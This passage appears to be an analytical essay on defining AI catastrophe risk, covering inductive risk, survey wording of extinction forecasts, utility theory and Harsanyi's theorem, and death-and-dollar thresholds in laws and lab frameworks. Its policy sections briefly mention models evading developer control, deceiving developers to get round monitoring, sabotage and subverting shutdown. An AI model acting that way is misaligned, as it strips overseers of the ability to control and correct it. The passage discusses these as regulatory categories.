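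A similar example in the encyclopedia concerns an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. The airline can make two mistakes. It can ground a sound plane (a false positive) or fly a defective one (a false negative). If p is the probability of a defect, the airline minimises expected badness by grounding the plane when

p × badness of flying a defective plane > (1 − p) × badness of grounding a sound one

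If flying a defective plane is 9,999 times as bad as a needless delay, the airline should ground the plane whenever the probability of a defect, p, is above 1 in 10,000. If the possible defect is in the coffee machine, and missing it is only three times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 25%. How bad each mistake is determines the threshold but not p.

Hansson gives an example where the threshold for claiming to know something changes while the evidence stays the same. While searching for lost ammunition, you open a revolver, check it carefully and find it empty. You would say you know it isn't loaded. Someone then points it at your head and asks whether they may pull the trigger. You say no, because you can't be completely certain. Hansson thinks this is rational, because people can't keep track of every small doubt and so treat most of what they believe as certain until the stakes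 rise. He concludes that the theory of knowledge cannot be independent of moral and other practical values.

The example is good evidence for the third step of Rudner's argument, but it doesn't show that the probability of a bullet depends on values. You could have estimated the probability at one in a million before and after the gun was pointed at you. Since nobody gains anything from pulling the trigger, even a one-in-a-million chance of a bullet is reason enough to refuse.

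### Whether scientists can report probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey used this distinction against Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. One of his reasons was that scientists usually can't know how people will use their results. For example, people should want stronger evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus if it is for children than if it is for pets. A scientist can't set one threshold that suits both uses, but can report one probability that people can use for either.

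On Jeffrey's view, a forecaster could report a 1% probability of extinction without saying whether 1% is high enough to justify stopping an AI project. Regulators, who have to weigh lives against benefits anyway, would make that value judgment.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 1% has accepted a second hypothesis, namely that the probability is 1%. The second hypothesis can also be wrong, and accepting it by mistake can also do harm. If the scientist reports only a probability for the second hypothesis, the same problem arises for a third.

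Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a credence differs from accepting a claim about that credence. You can be 90% confident that it will rain without considering the hypothesis "my confidence is 90%". This seems right about private credences, but it helps less with published ones. Someone who publishes a forecast has decided to stop collecting evidence, has probably rounded the number, and is inviting others to rely on it.

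Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) to choices that scientists make before they calculate a probability. In one of her cases, a study of rats exposed to the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many tumours they showed. A pathologist who is more worried about missing a carcinogen than about raising a false alarm has a reason to count the borderline cases as tumours, and any later estimate of the probability of cancer will depend on that count. The same could happen when evaluators read a record of what an AI system did and decide whether a false statement was a deception or a mistake.

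Hansson raised a related objection, that human minds are too limited to meet Jeffrey's ideal of never fully believing anything except truths of logic. To measure anything, for instance, scientists have to take for granted the theories behind their instruments. So any published probability depends on some claims that the forecaster accepted, and worries about error may have influenced which ones.

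These objections show that values can affect which number a scientist publishes, but not that the number is about values. If a cautious pathologist's count leads to a 3% probability of cancer and a relaxed pathologist's count leads to 2%, both figures are still estimates of how likely cancer is. Someone can ask which one the evidence better supports without asking whether cancer is bad. The pathologists can also limit the influence of their values by publishing both results and explaining how they counted the borderline cases.

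Douglas thought that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but must not take the place of evidence. This restriction also prevents an error in calculating expected badness. If forecasters raise the probability of extinction because extinction would be terrible, and a regulator then multiplies that probability by the badness of extinction, the badness is counted twice.

### Forecasts of evaluative events

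A probability is always the probability of some event. If forecasters need an evaluative concept to identify that event, they have to make value judgments, no matter how carefully they handle the evidence.

For example, a May 2021 survey went to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. They also estimated how likely this was to happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

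One respondent found the phrase "drastically less" confusing. It could describe a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still, or one in which everything goes terribly. This person would have given a higher number for the first meaning and a lower one for the second, and tried to choose a number in between. In a later discussion, the survey's designer said that losing 10% of humanity's potential would count as drastic, while another participant took the word to mean a loss of more than half. Two forecasters who expected exactly the same events could therefore have given different answers.

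AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has asked them to suppose that machines can outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so respondents have to judge what else would be that bad. In 2022 the average probability they gave "extremely bad" was 14%, according to *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, and the median was 5%. The share who gave it at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

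In the other wording, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This sounds more descriptive, but "similarly" severe can mean either that humans lose nearly all their power or that the loss is about as bad as extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, uses the second meaning, describing disempowerment that could be regarded as a catastrophe on a similar scale.

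*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, of whom 1,321 answered this question. For the next round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 researchers' email addresses in December 2024, analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. The median answer rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was also 10%. The models' answers may be weak evidence about the future, since the models could have learned the number from what people have written.

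Other forecasters have answered questions about deaths. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts on various risks tried to persuade one another. Its definitions of "catastrophe" and "extinction" were purely descriptive. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of all humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the institute used the same 10% threshold for an expert panel in May and June 2026.

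The invented case with four outcomes shows how much wording alone can matter. Everyone in this table assigns a probability of 3% to B (a million people die) and 1% each to C (people permanently lose control but live in comfort) and D (everyone dies).

| Event in the question | Outcomes that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 50 people | B and D | 4% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | D | 1% |
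| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | D, and perhaps C | 1% or 2% |
| AI makes the overall value of the future drastically less than it could have been | C, D, both or neither | 0%, 1% or 2% |

Only the last two answers depend on who is answering. In the third row, someone who thinks C is much less bad than extinction may leave C out. In the last row, someone who thinks human extinction would not make the future any less valuable may leave out D.

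The real surveys vary much more:

| Date | Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | Future's value drastically reduced because AI systems don't do what was intended | 30% |
| 2022 | Tournament: superforecasters; AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13%; 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament: superforecasters; AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38%; 3% |
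| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | The same | 10% |
| February 2026 | 59 attendees of a summit on existential security | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

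Values don't explain all these differences. The groups differ, and people who attend a summit on existential security are probably more worried than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when an audience at Harvard University answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Forecasters also disagree widely about events with purely descriptive definitions. The middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero.

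Wording can also matter for reasons unrelated to values. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely it was that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. This is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more probable than the general event. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 38% comes from the "extremely bad" question, which, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes, was conditional on AI that outperforms humans at everything.

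Public figures often leave the event vague. The same paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who put a 10–25% chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Hinton's similar figure of 10% was for the death of every human within a decade. Amodei's phrase could also cover events that most people would survive, and a listener has to decide which of those are catastrophic enough.

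Counting deaths removes this vagueness, but it can leave out the outcome that worries people most. Another forecasting study counted human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", defined as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. One critic guessed that this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI, because they saw no reason why a typical AI takeover would make the economy collapse or reduce the population so far. The study's definition would also exclude Outcome C.

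Some researchers include several kinds of harm in one question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 areas of risk. In 18 of these areas, they saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The study's severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, puts the global collapse of democracy at the same level. Writing the scale required deciding which harms belong together.

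Researchers have made that decision very differently. The expert panel of 2026 also forecast a "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% probability by 2050. If the two harms in each threshold are meant to be equally serious, one death is equivalent to $100,000 of damage in the study of 24 risks and to $2 billion in the panel's question.

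## Badness measured by preferences

An analyst who treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally serious has judged how the two harms compare. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, lets the analyst take such comparisons from someone else's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conventional division of labour in which moral philosophers evaluate cases without uncertainty, and decision theorists take those evaluations as given and add the probabilities. But a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 lets decision theorists fill in the badness term without any moral philosophy, using only an agent's preferences between gambles.

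### From gambles to numbers

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as the four outcomes of the invented deployment. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms about prospects. As claims about an agent's preferences, they are:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
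- Transitivity: if the agent likes one prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the agent likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of something else into two prospects doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If you prefer B to C, you also prefer a coin toss between B and D to a coin toss between C and D.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to D, some gamble between A and D is better than B for certain, and another is worse. The agent must therefore be willing to accept some chance of D, perhaps a tiny one, to get A instead of B.

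Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy axioms like these, we can assign each outcome a utility so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility (the sum of probability times utility). Any two sets of utilities that work for the same agent differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The axioms don't require the agent to be moral, or even selfish, so someone who wants everyone to die can satisfy all four.

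Gustafsson and Kowalczyk measure utility by imagining someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least. Bananas get a utility of 1 and coconuts 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a 50% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), strawberries have a utility of 0.5. If they would give up the strawberry for even a slim chance of a banana, strawberries have a much lower utility.

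The same method works for the invented case. Suppose Irene and Paul both like A best (the system kills nobody and humans keep control) and D least (everyone dies), so A gets 1 and D gets 0. In C, people live in comfort but permanently lose control. Irene's utility for C is the probability p at which she is indifferent between C and a gamble that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to D. Her p is 0.95, so she would accept up to a 5% chance of extinction to avoid C. Paul's is 0.05, so he would accept up to a 95% chance. Both give B, the accident that kills a million people, a utility of 0.99.

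The badness of an outcome can then be the utility it loses compared with A:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss for Irene | Loss for Paul | Irene's expected loss | Paul's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| C | 1% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 |
| D | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.0108 | 0.0198 |

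Irene and Paul agree about every fact and probability, but the deployment is nearly twice as risky by Paul's measure as by Irene's, and the whole difference comes from C.

These totals can be read as chances of extinction. Irene is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 5% chance of extinction, so we can replace C with that gamble without making the deployment better or worse for her. We can also replace B with a gamble with a 1% chance of extinction. The only outcomes left are A and D, and the overall probability of D is 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0108. Irene therefore regards the deployment as exactly as bad as a 1.08% chance of extinction with no other dangers. For Paul, the equivalent is 1.98%.

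The difference can affect what they choose. Suppose both assign a utility of 0.985 to a world without the AI system. Deploying it has an expected utility of 0.9892 for Irene and 0.9802 for Paul, so she would deploy it and he would not.

### What someone's utility does and doesn't describe

To "prefer" something can mean to think it better or to be disposed to choose it, as the philosopher John Broome explains in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008). Broome thinks getting up early on Saturdays would be better than lying in bed, but he sometimes stays in bed, so he isn't always disposed to choose what he thinks better. If Irene's preferences are dispositions to choose, "C has a badness of 0.05 by Irene's lights" passes Greaves's test. This claim could still be hard to verify, because nobody can offer Irene a real choice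 between C and a gamble on extinction. An analyst has to rely on her answers to strange hypothetical questions.

The claim is only about Irene, so it gives other people no reason to care. A dictator might put losing power at 0 and a famine at 0.99, and an analyst could report both numbers accurately without implying that the dictator's fall would be a catastrophe. To get from "Paul would risk almost anything to avoid C" to "C would be terrible", we need another premise, such as that whatever people strongly want to avoid is bad.

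Utilities also have no natural zero. Irene's preferences show that she likes B less than A, but not that B is bad. We chose to measure losses relative to A. If we had measured gains and losses relative to the world without the AI system, A would have counted as a gain.

The numbers also don't separate how much Irene dislikes C from how she feels about gambling. Suppose she and Paul both think C is exactly halfway between D and A in goodness. If Irene is cautious, she might need a 71% chance of A before she would risk extinction to escape C, while a reckless Paul might need only 25%. Their utilities for C would then be 0.71 and 0.25, even though they agree about how good C is.

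Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames the word "utility" for much of the confusion about this. Economists use it both for a person's well-being and for a number that represents the person's preferences, and the two need not match. Broome uses the name Bernoulli's Hypothesis for the assumption that they do match when the number comes from preferences about gambles. It implies that an hour of something good is no better for you than a coin toss between two hours and none. Many people would rather have the certain hour, and they don't seem to be making a mistake. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow warned that if economists used these utilities to evaluate social policies, people's "tastes for gambling" would govern the distribution of income.

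### Adding up different people's utilities

A government has to consider more than one person, but if it added Irene's expected loss to Paul's, the sum would depend on an arbitrary choice of units. We set the gap between A and D at 1 for both of them. If we set the gap between A and C at 1 instead, Irene's expected loss becomes 0.0108 ÷ 0.05 = 0.216 and Paul's becomes 0.0198 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.021. The deployment is now about ten times as risky for Irene as for Paul, although neither has changed any preference and both sets of numbers fit those preferences perfectly.

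A common unit would solve the problem, but the choice of unit determines how much each person counts. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known rules for combining preferences differ only in which unit they implicitly treat as the same for everyone. Arrow concluded that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024), but it is hard to do without such comparisons. According to *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), Arrow proved that a rule that uses only each person's ranking of three or more outcomes can't meet three modest conditions at once: it follows unanimous preferences, its ranking of any two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person dictates the result. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that allowing some comparisons between people removes this obstacle.

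In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good. If someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the one that person prefers is better.

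The third premise is the Pareto principle. These premises imply that one prospect is better than another exactly when it has a higher weighted sum of people's expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.5. We want to know how good it would be to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where a coconut each scores 0 and a banana each scores 1.

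A coin toss could decide what Ann and Bob get in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of her apple and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry under either plan, so both people are indifferent between the plans. By the Pareto principle, the plans are therefore equally good. This is possible only if the value of giving Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry equals the value of giving Ann alone her apple plus the value of giving Bob alone his strawberry.

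If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences matter, so giving her an apple is worth 0.6 times as much as giving her a banana. The same reasoning applies to Bob. The total is therefore

0.6 × Ann's weight + 0.5 × Bob's weight

Here Ann's weight is the value of an outcome in which she gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and Bob's weight is the value of the reverse.

One coin toss always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the other always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could object that the first is better, even though Ann and Bob don't care. The objection is more serious when lives are at stake. Suppose that all 8 billion people care only about their own survival. A 1% chance that everyone dies and a lottery that is certain to kill 80 million people both give each person a 1% chance of dying. Everyone is indifferent,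 so by the Pareto principle the two are equally bad. Many people would disagree, often because extinction would also prevent future lives, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves out because it assumes a fixed population.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake and that later writers gave sound proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the original also assumed, without stating it, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Their own proof relies on the same assumption. It is plausible when the outcomes are pieces of fruit, but extinction can't happen to Bob without also happening to Ann. They reply that ethics can consider cases that are only logically possible. Other mathematicians have proved the original theorem without the assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit.

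Whether or not the assumption holds, Harsanyi's theorem needs more than logic to get from a description of preferences to an evaluation. It relies on the Pareto principle, a premise that links what people prefer to what is better. This premise is much weaker than "extinction is bad", and many people would find it hard to reject, but it is still an evaluative claim.

### Where the weights come from

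Preferences do not determine how large Ann's weight should be compared with Bob's. Harsanyi hoped to find an answer in what he called extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. To compare his benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a new sailboat, he would ask how much a sailboat would be worth to him if he had his friend's hobby and sailing skills. He thought everyone would have the same extended preferences once they considered them properly.

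Broome sees no reason to expect this. He would rather have the life and character of a philosopher than those of an economist, even taking into account that he would value economics if he were an economist. Many economists presumably have the opposite preference. Harsanyi argued that such a difference must have a cause, and that people would agree if their preferences took the cause into account. Broome replies that the cause of a preference is not what the preference is about. Even if some people valued philosophy because of the stars they were born under, knowing this wouldn't make everyone value it equally.

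The economist Ken Binmore offered another solution. He argued that people tend to copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations, so extended preferences will converge in the long run. But in his model, people come to attribute stronger preferences to those with more bargaining power, so adding up preferences would give most of the goods to the powerful. Broome objects that Binmore's theory gives no grounds for these beliefs, even if it correctly predicts that people will hold them.

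A different problem is that the three premises can't all be true if people disagree about probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted probabilities as objective chances, and Broome points out that Harsanyi's proof assumes everyone knows these chances.

Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to race to build a powerful AI system. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to losing and 0.6 to a treaty that prevents the race. Each is 90% confident that it would win, so both prefer to race, and by the Pareto principle racing is better. But exactly one would win, so their utilities would sum to 1 if they race and 1.2 if they sign the treaty, which makes the treaty better if both states are weighted equally.

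Broome concludes that we must give up the Pareto principle, at least for uncertain prospects. He would keep it for complete histories of the world, which involve no uncertainty. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont objected to the principle for a related reason. As Greaves summarises it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, individuals may have the final say about their tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. This matters for AI because people disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Analysts who want to use people's preferences about AI should probably ask people how much they like each outcome and get the probabilities elsewhere.

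### Whether these utilities measure well-being

Harsanyi believed his theorem was an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which need not measure well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with a case in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is only about 3.2. The total well-being is ten in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but the equal distribution has the higher sum of utilities. Harsanyi's premises are therefore compatible with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

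Harsanyi never really answered this. He accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation", arguing that anyone who accepts the sum of utilities has accepted utilitarianism under another name. Sen could reply that people can care about how much better off someone is without thinking about gambles.

Broome gave a better defence. He doubts that people have any precise idea of *amounts* of well-being that they could compare with utilities. They can often tell that one life is better than another, but not that one improvement is exactly twice as large as another. Someone has to construct a scale, and Broome thinks gambles provide the most natural one. If two chances of losing something exactly balance one chance of gaining something else, it is natural to say that the gain is twice as large as the loss.

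In *Lessons from economics*, Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, since someone may reject a gamble just because risk is bad. But he thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. If the theorem's premises are true, the same utilities determine both how a person's possible gains and losses balance and how gains to one person balance losses to another. That makes them a plausible measure of how much better off someone is. Prioritarians can still disagree, but Broome thinks they have to explain how else to measure well-being.

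Greaves defends Harsanyi in a similar way, by analogy with the size of boxes. Whether one cubic box is "twice as big" as another has no answer until someone specifies whether "big" refers to width, the area of a side or volume. If "well-being" was equally vague before decision theory existed, Harsanyi was free to make it precise, although he should have said so.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he didn't think it made Harsanyi's argument succeed. He also argued that another of Broome's proposals requires facts about how strongly people prefer things, in addition to the axioms.

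The critics' main difficulty is finding a better scale. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that well-being adds up over time. They also ask how many people with a minor benefit are equivalent to one person with a large benefit, but this assumes that well-being adds up across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to show. Broome's choice seems at least as reasonable as these, but it is still a choice, and he says that it has moral consequences. It also means that cautious Irene and reckless Paul don't really agree about C. If gambles define amounts of well-being, C can't be halfway between D and A for both of them when their utilities for it are 0.71 and 0.25.

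### Whose preferences count

The Pareto principle is about what "everyone" prefers, so someone has to decide who that includes. That decision can matter more than the choice of units.

Even for living adults, an analyst has to select which preferences to count. Paul may dread C because he mistakenly thinks that machines in charge would separate children from their parents. Most philosophers who base well-being on preferences therefore use the ones people would have if they were well informed and thinking calmly. Broome adds that these improved versions of people should choose on behalf of their actual selves. If you were calm, a cup of coffee might be best for you, but right now you need a stiff drink. But an analyst who decides which preferences are good enough may be relying on a prior idea of what is good for people. If fully informed people would all agree because they would all see which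 life is better, then that life is better independently of their preferences.

Preferences about other people can also lead to double counting. Irene may fear extinction mostly because she loves her grandchildren. If an analyst adds her preferences to theirs, the grandchildren's survival counts twice, which gives it more weight than the survival of people whom nobody loves. Broome avoids this by considering only what people prefer on their own behalf. But that leaves out much of what worries people about C, such as what will become of humanity after they die.

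Future people can't report preferences yet, and which of them will exist depends partly on which outcome occurs. Those born after C might be content, because they have never known anything else or because the machines have shaped what they want. If the analyst includes their preferences, C could count as good, even if almost everyone alive today would hate it.

Researchers can offer animals choices between foods and gambles with food as the prize. In principle, they could use a pig's choices to assign it a utility for apples. They couldn't assign it a utility for C this way, because a pig has no preferences about who makes humanity's collective decisions. An analyst who wants to include pigs has to judge what C would be like for them, which requires a theory of what is good for pigs that doesn't depend on their preferences about C.

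AI systems present the opposite difficulty, because they can easily answer questions about C. Whether a language model's answers express preferences is disputed, but suppose they do and that these preferences satisfy the axioms. A developer could then train a system to prefer C to every other outcome and run ten billion copies of it. If each copy counted as much as a person, the copies could outweigh all 8 billion humans, and the developer's training decision might make C the best of the four outcomes. An analyst could exclude the copies because they can't suffer, or count them all as one individual, but would have to defend either rule with a claim about whose interests matter. Asking everyone which rule they prefer wouldn't help, because the analyst would first have to decide whether to ask the copies.

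## Badness measured by deaths and dollars

Regulators who count deaths don't have to ask anyone what they prefer, so they don't have to decide whether to include the preferences of copies of an AI system. "Dead" and "dollar" are also descriptive concepts. For these reasons, counting deaths and dollars is the most popular way to define the badness part of risk descriptively, both in AI policy and in older fields.

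### From reactors to standards bodies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. The study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, brought the expectation-value sense of "risk" into risk analysis. It defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by the magnitude of its consequences. In its example, Americans had about 15 million car accidents a year, with one death for every 300 accidents, so the risk was 15,000,000 × 1/300 = 50,000 deaths a year.

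Checking that calculation requires no opinion about death, but Rasmussen's team had to choose what to count. In the most extreme reactor accident for which they gave figures, about 3,300 people would die soon afterwards and about 45,000 more would die of cancer over the following decades. The best-known charts, in a summary for the public, compared reactors with dangers such as dam failures and meteorites, and counted only the early deaths. Including the cancer deaths would make the extreme accident more than 14 times as deadly. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in 1979, after a review panel criticised it as a poor description of the full study.

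Standards bodies have mostly avoided choosing a particular count. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines on managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good, so a hospital could list a patient's unexpected recovery as a risk. The definition arguably passes Greaves's test, since an organisation's objectives are a fact about it. But it makes risk relative to those objectives, so a company that aims to release its AI system first could list a safety law as a risk, and the government that passed the law could list the company's haste.

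The Society for Risk Analysis, whose earlier committee gave up on defining "risk", now publishes a glossary with several definitions of the word. One of them is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", which is evaluative. The glossary separately lists ways of measuring risk, such as the expected number of deaths in a given period. This arrangement is sensible because it lets an analyst use a descriptive measure without claiming that the measure is what "risk" means.

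The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It gives no method for combining them, and "harm" and "severity" are both at least partly evaluative. Lawmakers who want to know whether a particular AI system falls under a rule need something more specific.

### What AI laws and companies count

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is a law on the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All the harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

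- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended law and SB 53 define catastrophic risk identically.

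The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, sets no such number. It names four systemic risks: the kinds of weapons on California's list, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies define their own levels for each risk and decide which are acceptable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own set of safety rules, covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still applying it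 on 1 September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" rather than adopting a legal definition. The term refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic covers California's numbers in a separate document. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", but gives no number for either. This edition dates from April and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

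| Document | What counts | Cut-off | Causal conditions | Does loss of control count if nobody dies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Deaths, serious injuries, property losses | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | One incident; the model materially contributes in a listed way | Only if people are seriously injured or property losses are large enough |
| EU Code of Practice | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | None | The risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely | Yes, as its own category |
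| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Deaths, grave injuries, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Advanced AI makes the harm newly possible | Only if there are enough grave injuries or enough economic damage |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Severe harm, including deaths and property losses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, as one example | One incident; the model materially contributes | Yes, as its own category |
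| Anthropic | The most severe potential harms | None in general | Different for each threat | Yes, if sabotage makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Google | Severe harm | None | For misuse, harm beyond what would happen without generative AI | Yes, at a lower level |

The last column shows the biggest disagreement. In SB 53, a model's escape from its developer's control is one way a catastrophe can happen, and the catastrophe is the deaths, injuries or losses that follow. The EU Code treats people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model as a systemic risk in its own right. Anthropic's policy falls between the two. It covers sabotage by AI systems that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, so it can apply before anyone has died, but the sabotage still matters because of what it may lead to.

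Google tracks models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It places this capability in its lower tier, for significant but not severe harm. The tier marks the point where such risks may begin to arise, so this placement doesn't necessarily mean Google thinks a permanent loss of control would be a moderate harm. Google's higher tier covers models that speed up or automate AI research, which could make the risks severe.

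SB 53 separately lists "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. One is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This counts even if it has done no harm, so developers must report some losses of control that the law's definition of catastrophe leaves out.

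The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by including "loss-of-control" scenarios in its definition of an adverse AI incident. If a system subverted its shutdown mechanism, that would count as an incident even if nobody was harmed.

### The four outcomes by number of deaths

Counting deaths fills the missing column in the invented case:

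| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | More than 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing happens | 95% | 0 | 0 | No |
| B: an accident | 3% | 1 million | 30,000 | Yes |
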